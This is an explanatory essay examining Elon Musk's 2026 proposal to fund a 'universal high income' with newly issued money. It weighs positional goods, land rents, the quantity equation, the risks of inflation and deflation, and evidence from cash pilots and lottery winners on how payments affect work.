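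The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Their value depends on other people not having them. Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* quotes the book's definition, which covers two groups. Some goods are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense", such as a top floor or a seat on a company's board. Others, such as a quiet beach, become crowded as more people use them. Fred Hirsch contrasted both with material goods, which machines can produce in ever larger numbers. His chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* concludes that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction or exclusive access.

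In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) drew a similar line between absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, and relative needs, whose satisfaction makes people feel superior to others. He thought absolute needs had a limit but relative needs might have none, because they rise with the general standard of living.

Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, which could be enough to solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. An eightfold rise over a century requires growth of only 2.1 percent a year. If Keynes was right, a society could meet everyone's absolute needs with far less output than Musk predicts. But even a thousandfold rise would not satisfy people who want to be above their neighbors.

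Hirsch's critics accept that positional goods exist but think he overstated their importance. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, agrees that not everyone can have a vacation home in the Hamptons or send their children to Harvard, but finds Hirsch's conclusions "needlessly gloomy". Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejected the idea that growth only raises the price of scarce positional goods. Both criticisms help Musk's case, because a family that moves from a damp basement to a bright apartment with a terrace is better off even if someone else still has the top floor.

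The X user's question is still unanswered for the top floor. Suppose three people with incomes of $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000 bid for the apartment there, and the government sends each of them another $1 million a year. The highest earner can still outbid the others, and the apartment now costs more. A lottery or a waiting list could choose someone else, but two of the three would still go without it.

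### Houses, land and schools

Pratyush Rai, who runs Merlin AI, made a broader version of this objection soon after Musk's April post. According to Fox Business, he wrote that if everyone gets a large check, everyone will compete for the same "houses, land, schools, lifestyle".

Some things on his list are scarcer than others. Builders can put up more houses, and schools can hire more teachers or use AI tutors, so everyone could have a good education. But not everyone can attend the most prestigious school, because its prestige depends on turning most applicants away. The supply of land is the hardest to increase. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will make knowledge and design very cheap, but lists land, energy and human time among the things that will remain limited.

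The United States is already short of homes. Briefs' *Musk's "Universal High Income" Pitch Hits A 4 Million-Home Wall* (2026) cites an estimate by Realtor.com economists that the country needs 4 million to 10 million more. They blame more than a decade of building too little, and the shortage grew in 2025 because new households formed faster than builders finished homes. If people received the checks before more homes were built, they would bid against each other for the existing ones.

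Followers of Henry George, the American economist who wrote *Progress and Poverty* (1879), expect landowners to gain most from that bidding. Dramé (2026), in *What Would Henry George Say?*, accepts Musk's argument for goods whose supply can grow with demand, but not for land. If every tenant in a city gets another $1,000 a month, the amount of land near the center stays the same, so tenants offer more for good locations and landlords collect part of the payment as higher rent. George proposed paying citizens a dividend out of rising land values. Dramé sees the problem as a reason to control land prices, not to reject the checks.

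How much of the payment would landlords get? Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, offers a model of how automation affects rents. It has a good that machines make, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that people can either consume directly or use to make the automated good. Total land rent, measured in the basic resource, is

land rent = (β ÷ γ) × (M − qX).

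M is the total amount of the basic resource, and qX is the amount that goes into automated goods. The ratio β ÷ γ measures how much people value land compared with consuming the basic resource directly.

Suppose β ÷ γ is 1 and M is 100. If automated goods use up 40 of M, land rent is 60. If automation makes the goods so cheap that they use up only 10, rent rises to 90, because people have more left over to bid for land. But if people buy so many more of the cheaper goods that the goods use up 60, rent falls to 40. So automation does not always raise rents in this model. Rent in this example also could not exceed 100, however productive the machines became.

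The model also gives a reason to doubt that landlords would take the whole check. When a tax moves money from one person to another, the taxpayer has less to spend on land, so the price of land rises only if the recipient spends more of each extra dollar on it than the taxpayer would have. Tenants might well spend a larger share on land than taxpayers would, but probably not the whole check.

Equal checks would still not give people equal amounts of land. In Song's model, a person's share of the land depends partly on purchasing power and partly on how much land they already own. If the two count equally, someone with average purchasing power and no land ends up with half the average share. The model leaves out new construction, though, and Song tests it only on simulated economies, so it can't predict actual rents.

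### More building and new places

The best reply to the housing objection is that robots could build the homes. If output rose a hundredfold and construction kept pace, builders could easily supply 10 million homes. The shortage would then last only where something other than labor and materials limited construction, such as a city's permit rules, which neither Musk's checks nor his robots would change.

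More building can also make land less scarce. Taller buildings fit more homes on the same plot, and self-driving cars could make long commutes easier to bear. In Banks's Culture, most people live on artificial worlds, mainly giant rings in space called Orbitals. He calculated that the matter in one Earth-sized planet could make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times Earth's surface area, or 30,000 times in total. Banks admitted that the materials are beyond anything people can realistically imagine now, and that such rings may be physically impossible.

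New places would lower the price of old ones by giving people somewhere else to go, but they would not create a second Central Park with Manhattan around it. If builders put a tower on every plot beside the park, more people could live beside it, but the towers would block each other's views.

Musk partly anticipated this objection. In 2023 he said that only the things we define as scarce would still be scarce. His remark covers only socially imposed scarcity, where someone has chosen to limit the supply, as with a numbered print or an exclusive club. Hirsch's definition also includes physical scarcity, such as that of apartments overlooking Central Park, which are scarce because of where the park is.

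People can also invent new ways to stand out. Semafor expects them to keep finding new things to value, and Banks imagined that people who crave power would spend their time on elaborate virtual-reality games. With thousands of contests, many more people could be at the top of something. But winning a game nobody else follows would mean little to someone who wanted to be admired.

### Whether the output would reach everyone

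Musk has said least about how the extra output would reach everyone. UTS's *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance* (2026) asks what mechanism would turn technological abundance into a penthouse for everyone. Musk has proposed the federal check and said that all will be well if AI has good values and cares about humanity. People in the Culture don't need a check because the machines supply them directly, but in the United States the machines would have owners. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

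Most people could gain even if the owners of the machines kept nearly everything. Suppose output rises a hundredfold while the share going to the poorest 90 percent falls from half to one-twentieth. Their share would be a tenth of what it was, but they would still be ten times richer on average. Many of them could afford the large rooms and the terrace. But they would have a much smaller share of the money available to bid for land, so the owners could outbid them for any location both groups wanted.

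## Paying people by issuing money

A federal check could let people who own no machines buy what the machines produce, but the government would have to fund it. Most people who design a basic income name the taxes they would raise or the spending they would cut. Musk instead wants the government to create new money, and he expects AI and robots to produce enough extra goods to keep prices from rising.

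### Payments from taxes and spending cuts

Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend, the main promise of his 2020 campaign, would have paid $1,000 a month to every US citizen over 18. The country had about 235 million adult citizens, so the gross cost would have been around $2.8 trillion a year. Yang proposed covering part of it with a 10 percent value-added tax, which works much like a national sales tax. People would also have had to choose between the dividend and some existing benefits, which would have offset some of the remaining cost.

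In 2016, 77 percent of Swiss voters rejected a basic income. The ballot text didn't specify an amount or a source of money, but the campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child. The Swiss government estimated the cost at 208 billion francs a year, about 30 percent of GDP, and calculated where the money could come from.

| Source of money | Billion francs a year |
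|---|---|
| Deducting up to 2,500 francs a month from each person's earnings | 128 |
| Savings on existing benefits | 55 |
| Further spending cuts or tax increases | 25 |
| Total | 208 |

More than 60 percent of the money would have come out of wages, so this plan too would lose most of its funding if machines took over all paid work.

Musk was once associated with a plan to fund payments through spending cuts. In February 2025, when Musk was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump said he might pay a fifth of its savings to Americans. Barrington (2026) writes in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* that the checks could have reached $5,000 per taxpaying household, but only if DOGE had saved $2 trillion. The plan never became law.

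### What Musk has said about new money

Musk used to argue against sending everyone money. During the lockdowns of May 2020, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a government could not simply "send cheques to everybody" and expect all to be well, Blockchain News reported. He reasoned that if people don't make things, there is nothing to buy. He still holds that there must be goods to buy, but he now supports checks because he expects machines to make them.

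In his post of 17 April 2026, Musk predicted only that output would outgrow the money supply, so there would be no inflation. He was more explicit in a video clip that spread on X the same day. "We're basically just issuing money to people," he said, according to QOSHE's *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income And Deflation*. The clip is the clearest evidence that he means to fund the payments with new money rather than taxes.

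Musk had said in the post that the checks would not cause inflation, but he soon argued that the economy would need them. If AI and robots increase output, he wrote, "you must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation," as Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* reported on 22 April. In June he added that "we will desperately be fighting deflation" once AI runs the economy, according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*.

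In July, Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he was fine with paying "trillions in tax", but his plan does not depend on it. He said governments should simply "issue people cheques", because deflation would be a bigger problem than inflation (The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*). In an exchange quoted in the Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?*, Beddoes raised the risk of inflation, and Musk replied that inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services". He said a government could "create money in the database" and prices would still fall if output grew faster than the money supply.

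### The quantity equation

Musk's argument is a version of the quantity equation, MV = PY. M is the amount of money, V is its velocity (how many times a year people spend the average dollar), P is the price level and Y is real output. Both sides equal total spending, so the equation is always true.

Dividing by Y gives P = MV ÷ Y. The table applies this to five cases.

| Money | Velocity | Output | Calculation | Prices |
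|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | Unchanged | Up 5% | 1.20 ÷ 1.05 = 1.14 | Up 14% |
| Up 20% | Unchanged | Up 50% | 1.20 ÷ 1.50 = 0.80 | Down 20% |
| Up 20% | Up 25% | Up 50% | 1.20 × 1.25 ÷ 1.50 = 1.00 | Unchanged |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 50% | 1.00 ÷ 1.50 = 0.67 | Down 33% |
| Unchanged | Down 10% | Up 50% | 0.90 ÷ 1.50 = 0.60 | Down 40% |

Musk's arithmetic is therefore right when velocity is constant. A government can create money without raising prices if output grows at least as fast as the money supply. In his example to The Economist, output rises by 1,000 percent, to eleven times its old level, so the money supply could also grow elevenfold without inflation.

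But velocity can change. The Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics and opposes the checks, objects that Musk ignores how much money people want to hold. If people want to hold less, they spend faster, which raises velocity and makes prices higher than they would otherwise be. In the third row, faster spending cancels out the 20 percent fall in prices shown in the second. The US money supply grew by about a quarter in the year to February 2021, yet inflation stayed low at first because households saved much of their pandemic relief. Inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022, after people had started spending again and supply chains had broken down.

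Velocity also explains why Musk might want the money to go to ordinary people. Suppose a factory replaces its workers with robots and doubles its output. The owners receive the income that used to go to wages. If they spend less of it than the workers did, velocity falls and the factory cannot sell everything it makes at the old price. Checks would give the former workers money to buy the goods. Taxing the owners to fund the same checks would also do this, without any new money.

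### How large a check new money could fund

The equation also sets a limit on the checks. Suppose the money supply equals 70 percent of a year's GDP, which is roughly the US ratio for M2, a measure that covers cash and most bank deposits. If prices and velocity stay constant, money can grow only as fast as output, so the most the government can issue is

new money per person = growth rate of output × 0.7 × GDP per head.

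With 2025 GDP per head of $90,012, growth of 4.3 percent would cover a check of about $2,700 a year, and larger checks would require much faster growth.

| Yearly payment to each person | Growth needed in that year for stable prices |
|---|---|
| $2,700 | 4.3% |
| $15,000 | 24% |
| $50,000 | 79% |
| $100,000 | 159% |

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are based on the government creating all the new money. Commercial banks now create most new money by making loans. Unless Congress or the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, restrained bank lending, the government would create only part of the new money, and the checks would have to be smaller.

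The limit depends on how fast output grows, not on its size. Suppose AI multiplies output a hundredfold over 30 years and growth then stops. Musk's method could fund checks during the boom, but afterward the government could issue no new money without raising prices, even though the country would be extremely rich. To keep paying, the government would have to collect taxes or draw income from property.

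### Disinflation, deflation and debt

When Musk warned of "massive disinflation" in April, he probably meant deflation, the word he normally uses. Deflation means that prices fall. In disinflation, prices keep rising but more slowly, as when inflation drops from 3.4 percent to 1 percent. The difference matters for his argument because a drop in inflation from 3.4 percent to the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target would be welcome, and nobody would need to issue checks to prevent it.

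Economists who expect AI to restrain prices mostly predict disinflation. Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*, quotes Rick Rieder of the investment firm BlackRock, who wrote that AI may produce "disinflationary growth" by lowering unit costs and raising output. Reason opposes the checks but agrees that AI will push prices down, citing translation, which became cheaper as AI improved, while customers bought more of it. But customers who save money on translation can spend it on something else, so a fall in one price does not show that the general price level will fall.

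Deflation would be a problem mainly for people in debt. A family that owes $300,000 still owes $300,000 after prices fall by 20 percent, but that money now buys what $375,000 bought before. People may also put off purchases if they expect lower prices, which reduces the velocity of money and pushes prices down further.

Fortune (2026) objects that deflation would also raise the real value of the US government's debt. That is true, but a government's ability to pay depends on its tax revenue, which depends on GDP in dollars. Suppose a government owes 125 percent of GDP, about what the US owes. In the table's second row, prices fall by 20 percent, but MV rises by 20 percent, and so does GDP in dollars. With no new borrowing, the debt drops to 104 percent of GDP. If the government had issued no money, GDP in dollars would not have grown and the debt would have stayed at 125 percent. So Musk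 has a point that a fast-growing economy needs more money. But the Federal Reserve can already supply it by cutting interest rates or buying bonds, so the need for money is not by itself a reason to send checks.

### Payments that arrive before the output

Workers need help as soon as they lose their jobs, but AI may take years to raise output by 50 percent. Suppose the government increases the money supply by 20 percent at once, and output is 5 percent above its starting level after one year and 50 percent above it after two. If the velocity of money stays constant, prices rise 14 percent in the first year and then fall 30 percent in the second, ending 20 percent below where they began. The forecast of lower prices would be correct, but fixed incomes would buy less in the first year, and anyone who borrowed at the peak would find the debt harder to repay in the second.

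On a podcast released on 30 November 2025, Musk said that AI had not yet made output grow faster than the money supply, which he said was growing because of federal deficits of about $2 trillion a year (PolitiQuote's *AI has not yet made enough of an impact on productivity*). He was answering a question about why there was still inflation if AI makes deflation inevitable. He guessed that output growth would overtake money growth in "three years or less", which means by the end of 2028.

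Data from 2026 do not yet show this happening. Barrington, writing in September, reports that consumer prices had risen 3.4 percent. Output per person, measured by FRED's series on real GDP per head, rose only 1.8 percent over the year to the third quarter. At those rates, spending per person is growing by about 5.3 percent. Output per person would have to grow almost three times as fast to keep prices flat, even before the government sent any checks.

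Some of that inflation had little to do with money. In June 2026, the journalist Larry Edelman said in EconoFact's *Making Sense of Economic Cross Currents* (2026) that oil prices were the big factor. An oil shock can fade, so the 3.4 percent figure does not disprove Musk's forecast for 2028, but it does mean that large checks funded by new money would probably raise prices if they began now.

A government could avoid the timing problem by waiting until output had grown and then issuing money to match. Unemployed people would get no help until then unless the government paid for it with taxes or borrowing.

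### Prices that move in different directions

The economist Peter C. Earle argues in The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* that inflation cannot be reduced to a single ratio of money to output, because new money reaches some people and industries before others and AI will not cut every cost equally. He expects digital services and standardized manufacturing to get much cheaper, while energy and land stay scarce. He also says issuing money creates no real income and only redistributes claims on what the economy produces.

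If machine-made goods get 40 percent cheaper while electricity and care from human nurses get 20 percent more expensive, a household that spends half its budget on each group would see its living costs fall by 10 percent. An elderly couple who spend 80 percent of their budget on electricity and care would see their costs rise by 8 percent. Official figures could show deflation while the couple's check bought less each year.

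The quantity equation is about the average price, so Earle's objection does not refute it. Musk could also reply that the checks are meant to redistribute claims on output, since people without wages would otherwise have none. But to keep a "high" income high for everyone, the government would have to watch the prices of what recipients buy.

### Whether the checks would bankrupt the government

Sanjeev Sanyal, the Indian economist who said that Musk's plan would bankrupt any government, also wrote that AI and robots will not outproduce "money or demand" by enough to prevent inflation, Fox Business reports. He thinks Musk wrongly assumes that people want a fixed amount of things. According to Business Today's *Elon Musk's universal high income will bankrupt any nation* (2026), he argued that the modern economy already produces more than the richest person in 1800 could have imagined, so by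 Musk's logic there should be no jobs and no inflation today.

The example shows that abundance does not prevent inflation by itself. Output has grown enormously since 1800, but the money supply has grown faster over the whole period. Output can sometimes grow faster than money, as it did in the US between 1873 and 1896. Prices fell for much of that time, and farmers with mortgages then campaigned for the government to issue more money.

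Fortune notes that the US government borrows in its own currency and that the Federal Reserve can buy its bonds. The United States can always create the dollars it owes, so paying people too much is more likely to cause high inflation than bankruptcy. Sanyal's warning about bankruptcy applies more directly to a country that borrows in foreign money, or to a government that refuses to let its central bank pay the bills.

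If the government borrowed the money instead, the debt could grow out of control. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 households in an economy where machines' share of tasks rises from half to about 95 percent. In two versions, the state pays a universal income, spends another 10 percent of output on running costs and collects a 15 percent income tax. It borrows to cover the gap, and interest on the debt grows faster than the economy. By the end, the state's net worth is about minus 420 times output per head. With a 30 percent income tax, the state can pay a universal income, stay solvent and gradually buy a majority of the economy's shares.

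Wossnig concludes that a state's solvency depends on whether its taxes are high enough to cover what it has promised. Owning company shares did not keep the states with the 15 percent tax solvent. The simulation does not test Musk's plan directly, because its states borrow rather than issue money to pay for the checks. Growth in the model also slows as automation is completed, whereas Musk expects very fast growth and interest rates near zero. Under those conditions, the debt would shrink relative to GDP. But if growth eventually slowed, a government that relied on borrowing would face the problem Wossnig describes, and one that relied on new money would face inflation.

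Fast growth may not be enough to cover even the existing debt, and the checks would add to it. Pringle (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix the $40* on a study that found even the most optimistic AI scenario would not eliminate the shortfall in US public finances.

### Taxes to limit spending

Widerquist wants to tax wealthier people to guard against inflation because he thinks a government cannot rely on AI to hold down prices "year-after-year-after-year". Besides raising revenue, such a tax makes wealthier people spend less, which leaves more goods for the recipients of the checks to buy.

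A government could fund the checks with both taxes and new money. At 4.3 percent growth, new money could cover about $2,700 of a $15,000 check, and taxes would have to offset the other $12,300. Faster growth would reduce the taxes needed, and at 24 percent growth the checks would require none. Musk and Widerquist therefore disagree mostly about how fast the economy will grow.

Taxing only the rich is an inefficient way to limit inflation, though, because they save much of their income. Wossnig's model assumes that people spend 85 cents of each dollar they earn from work and 35 cents of each dollar from capital. If recipients spent their checks as workers spend wages, the government would have to take about $2.40 from owners of capital to offset the spending from each $1 it paid out. A value-added tax like Yang's would reduce spending more directly, but poorer people would pay some of it.

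### Who would have to approve the money

Under the Constitution, the Treasury can spend only what Congress has appropriated by law. Barrington points out that it therefore cannot start paying people whenever it likes, though Musk talks as if it could. The Treasury does not set the money supply either. The government covers a deficit by selling bonds, mostly to banks and other investors. The Federal Reserve can then buy bonds from the banks and pay by crediting their accounts with new money, as the Mises Institute explains.

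Musk's plan would therefore need Congress to approve the checks and the Federal Reserve to buy enough bonds. The two acted together in 2020, when Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult and the Federal Reserve bought large amounts of government debt. But the Federal Reserve makes its own decisions and has a legal duty to keep prices stable. It would have good reason to buy the bonds if deflation threatened, but it could refuse if inflation was already above its target. The Treasury would then have to borrow from investors at whatever interest rate they demanded.

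Congress could try to prevent overspending by tying the checks to economic growth. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Elon Musk, the accidental monetarist?* recommends a similar rule for monetary policy in general, under which the central bank keeps money growth in line with real output. If the checks followed such a rule, they would shrink whenever growth slowed and stop in a recession, when more people are losing their jobs.

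## A permanent income in place of wages

A check that shrank in every slowdown would be hard to live on, and some people might have no other income if AI took their jobs for good. Press accounts have called Musk's proposal permanent, which could mean that the payments have no end date, that the lost jobs never come back, or that the check is people's main income for the rest of their lives.

Musk's April post does not contain the word "permanent". The word comes from TheStreet, a financial news site, whose report in the Miami Herald described "a permanent, federally funded universal income program". The same report says Musk sees today's job losses as part of a transition, not a terminal decline, which suggests he does not think all of them will last. PJ Media (2026), a conservative site, calls the checks "recurring", but recurring checks could still stop after, say, five years.

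### Three meanings of "permanent"

Supporters of UBI already want payments with no end date. Widerquist and Van Parijs look for the largest payment an economy can sustain, which assumes that the payments continue. Permanence therefore does not distinguish a universal high income from a basic one.

A universal high income has a separate purpose from a basic income only if many people can never earn a salary again and would otherwise become an underclass. It would then be their main income for life.

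A payment or a job loss can be permanent in one way and not in others. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund with no end date, but the $1,606 it paid in 2019 was too little to live on. A miner whose pit closes when he is 58 may never work again, yet his unemployment benefit runs out. A disability pension can be someone's main income for life in a country where nearly everyone else works.

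### Payments that end

The US government has sent checks to most of the population before, but only as one-off payments. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, list three rounds during the pandemic: $1,200 per adult in March 2020, $600 that December and $1,400 in March 2021. These totaled $3,200 for an adult and $2,500 for a child, or $11,400 for a family of four, with less for people on higher incomes. That money could help a waiter through a temporary closure, but it could not replace his wages if the restaurant never reopened.

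Pilot programs make regular payments but end on a set date. In Stockton, California, 131 residents received $500 a month for two years from February 2019. Smith (2026) writes in *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* that cities in 35 states followed, and that Republicans then tried to ban such programs. Corinth and Mayhew count 122 US pilots that began between 2017 and 2025, which on average paid $616 a month for about 18 months.

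Jason Stockwood, the British minister, wants income support for a different purpose, which is to help people retrain. According to Rogelberg, he said the government would have to think about how to "soft-land those industries that go away", with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong learning. Retraining makes sense only if there are other jobs to train for, so he treats workers' unemployment as temporary even when their industry is gone for good.

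| Payment | No end date | Assumes jobs will not return | Could replace a salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic checks | No | No | No |
| Stockton pilot | No | No | No |
| Stockwood's support | Not stated | No, people would retrain | Not stated |
| Santens's UBI | Yes | No | No |
| Musk's April proposal | Not stated | Not stated | Implied by "high" |

### When to begin long-term support

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects a significant part of the workforce to need long-term income support if AI displaces many workers and "permanently drives down the demand for labor". He names UBI as one option and would fund it by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Until then, he favors temporary measures such as wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers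 who avoid layoffs.

Anthropic's own proposals depend on the level of unemployment. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published alongside the essay in June 2026, recommends training grants and wage insurance if unemployment is about 5 percent, and more generous unemployment insurance at about 10 percent. Only "unprecedented" unemployment would call for replacing the incomes of a large share of workers on a lasting basis. The summary gives no figure for that level, but it could be very high, since unemployment reached about 25 percent in the Great Depression.

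High unemployment does not prove that jobs have gone for good. The US rate jumped from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.8 percent in April, but most of the lost jobs soon came back. But if a government waits several years to be sure that job losses are permanent, people could use up their savings and lose their homes.

Santens and Widerquist avoid this problem by proposing to start now, with a payment today's economy can afford. They argue that low pay and insecure work already justify a UBI and that mass unemployment may never come. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It warns that people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, and it wants governments to watch wages and labor force participation as well as unemployment.

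Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, adds a practical reason not to rely on unemployment insurance. Claimants need a work record, so a graduate who cannot find a first job may get nothing. She also told Rogelberg that people who profit from AI may later ask why they should "pay for all these people's problems". Just as homeowners buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down, voters might agree more easily to a UBI now, while nobody knows exactly who will gain from AI and who will lose.

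If the government started now, though, it would move large sums through the tax system for a problem that might stay small, and some people would work less while employers still needed them.

### Whether the lost jobs would come back

Reason rejects the idea of lasting joblessness, arguing that machines have been taking over human tasks for about 300 years and that there are more jobs than ever. The Indian economist Sanjeev Sanyal similarly accuses Musk of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people.

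Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo explains how automation can create jobs through what he calls the "Jevons employment effect". In an example from Fortune (2026), if legal services become cheaper, more people and businesses buy them, and the country may need more lawyers.

Whether this happens depends on how much of the work is left for people:

hours of human work = amount sold × human hours needed for each unit.

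Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours. If AI cuts that to five, clients have to buy twice as many contracts to keep lawyers equally busy. If AI cuts it to one hour, they have to buy ten times as many. If AI does the whole job, no increase in demand will create work for lawyers.

Past machines always left something for people to do, either in the same industry or in a new one. Amodei thinks AI may differ because he considers it "a general labor substitute for humans", not a replacement for particular jobs. If he is right, AI could also do the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. He also says AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies, and Fortune considers this the point at which the Jevons argument breaks down. Speed alone could leave people out of work for years while they retrained, but unemployment would be permanent only if AI took the new jobs as well.

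Reason replies that people would keep a comparative advantage even if machines were better at everything. Suppose a robot can do the work of 50 bookkeepers or five gardeners. While robots are scarce, their owners will earn more by using them for bookkeeping, and people can do the gardening. But if robots become plentiful and cost $10 an hour to run, a customer can get five gardeners' work for $10, so a human gardener can charge only about $2 an hour. The gardener would still have a job but could not live on the pay unless prices had also fallen a long way.

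Reason's other argument, that people value human contact, is harder to answer. A robot's running cost does not limit the pay of a barber, teacher or musician whose customers want a human. Reason points out that many people still work in offices although they could do the same work remotely. Universal checks might create more such jobs, because people who had lost their wages could still afford to hire each other. It is unclear whether there would be enough of them for everyone who wanted one.

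The labor data cannot settle the dispute. Employers blamed AI for over 27,000 of the job cuts they announced in the first three months of 2026, 40 percent more than a year earlier, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas reported by the Miami Herald. US employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month, so the AI cuts amounted to well under 1 percent of normal layoffs over the same length of time. But announced cuts don't include people who were never hired, and they don't show how many laid-off workers found new jobs.

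Reason's main example is translation in 2023, when some translators specialized in legal or medical texts, some used AI to work faster and others left the industry. AI has improved a lot since then, so the example is weak evidence of how today's systems will affect jobs.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) calls the nature, timing and size of AI's effects "highly uncertain" and compares several scenarios. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected most adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly.

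### What monthly cash did to work

Cash can change how much people work in two ways. The "income effect" is people's tendency to take more time off as they get richer. The "substitution effect" comes from a change in what an extra hour of work pays, as when a benefit shrinks with each dollar earned. An unconditional payment has only an income effect, unless the government raises taxes on wages to fund it. The payment could also help some people work more, for example by paying for childcare or a car.

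The most detailed US evidence comes from a trial run by the research organization OpenResearch and partly funded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers the trial's 3,000 participants, who were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas and Illinois, and had an average household income of about $29,900. A randomly chosen group of 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, starting in November 2020. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month.

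The larger payments had a moderate effect on work:

| Outcome | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Share of recipients with a job | 3.9 percentage points lower |
| Recipients' working time | 1 to 2 hours a week less |
| Recipients' own income, without the payments | About $1,800 a year less |
| Household income, for each dollar received | About 29 cents less |

Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs. The payments had no significant effect on the number of degrees earned, though younger recipients may have studied more. The effect on income grew over the three years.

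Other pilots have had very different results. Corinth and Mayhew reviewed 30 randomized pilots and found that the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, it fell by an average of 3.2 points. The table compares those four with Stockton.

| Pilot | Monthly payment | Months | Recipients | Change in share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
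| Stockton | $500 | 24 | 131 | +7 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | Up to $400 | 9 | 1,067 | +0.2 points |
| Compton, California | About $450 | 24 | 695 | −5 points |
| Los Angeles | $1,000 | 12 | 3,202 | −4 points |
| OpenResearch | $1,000 | 36 | 1,000 | −3.9 points |

The larger pilots are more reliable because chance affects their results less. In Stockton's small pilot, a difference of 7 percentage points is about nine people. But a large pilot can still have weak data, as in Los Angeles, where researchers lost track of 55 percent of the original participants. OpenResearch kept in touch with nearly all of its sample and used employers' official earnings records.

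Supporters of cash payments interpret the evidence more favorably. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programs. But some of the evidence comes from participants' own accounts and from studies without random assignment. Many pilots also began as the economy was recovering from the pandemic, when people were finding jobs anyway. In the OpenResearch trial, incomes rose in both groups, but less among people who received $1,000. Without a control group, the payments would have appeared to raise earnings.

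### What lottery winners did

No pilot has paid a professional salary, but some lottery prizes come closer. Golosov, Graber and colleagues used tax records to follow about 90,000 working-age Americans who won at least $30,000 (*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, 2023). They compared each person's earnings before and after the win, using people who won in later years as a control group.

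Winners' earnings fell quickly and stayed lower. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, a household earned about 50 cents less from work. Higher-income households cut back more than poorer ones, which suggests that a payment large enough to appeal to professionals could reduce earnings more than one would expect from pilots with low-income recipients.

Swedish lottery winners reduced their earnings much less than American winners did. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that a prize of about $140,000 reduced a winner's yearly earnings by about $1,500, or 5.5 percent of the average, for more than ten years. By the American estimate, the same prize would reduce household earnings by about $3,200 a year. Some of the Swedish prizes resembled a high income, paying about $1,400 to $7,000 a month for 10 to 50 years.

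These studies imply very different effects from a check of $50,000 a year. If the effect grew in proportion to the payment, household earnings would fall by $25,000 at the American lottery rate and by $14,500 at the OpenResearch rate. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that the youngest winners give up at most 17 cents of earnings per dollar over their lifetimes, which would come to $8,500. At $100,000 a year, the American lottery rate implies that a household earning $50,000 would stop working altogether.

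Most American wins also provided far less than a high income. After tax, the median prize was worth about $44,000 per adult, or roughly $1,900 a year if spread over the winner's remaining life. The $50,000 prediction therefore depends on people responding to a very large payment as they would to a modest one.

### Why a high income for everyone could have different effects

OpenResearch's recipients knew when their money would stop, and the organizers reminded them repeatedly in the final year. Someone who leaves a good job because of a three-year payment may struggle to get that job back when the money ends. A payment of $1,000 a month would also total $480,000 over 40 years, before interest, compared with $36,000 over three years. For both reasons, a permanent payment would probably reduce work more than a temporary one of the same monthly size.

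When only a few people get the money, their friends and neighbors keep working as before. If everyone received a high income, retiring at 35 might become normal. Corinth and Mayhew warn that a permanent, universal payment could change social norms around work. Employers might also have to raise wages, which would persuade some people to stay in their jobs and give firms another reason to automate.

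Charities and local governments funded pilots without raising recipients' taxes on each extra hour of work. A national program might need higher taxes on wages, unless it was funded by AI companies or newly created money. Higher wage taxes would add a substitution effect, meaning an incentive to work less because people keep less of their pay for each extra hour.

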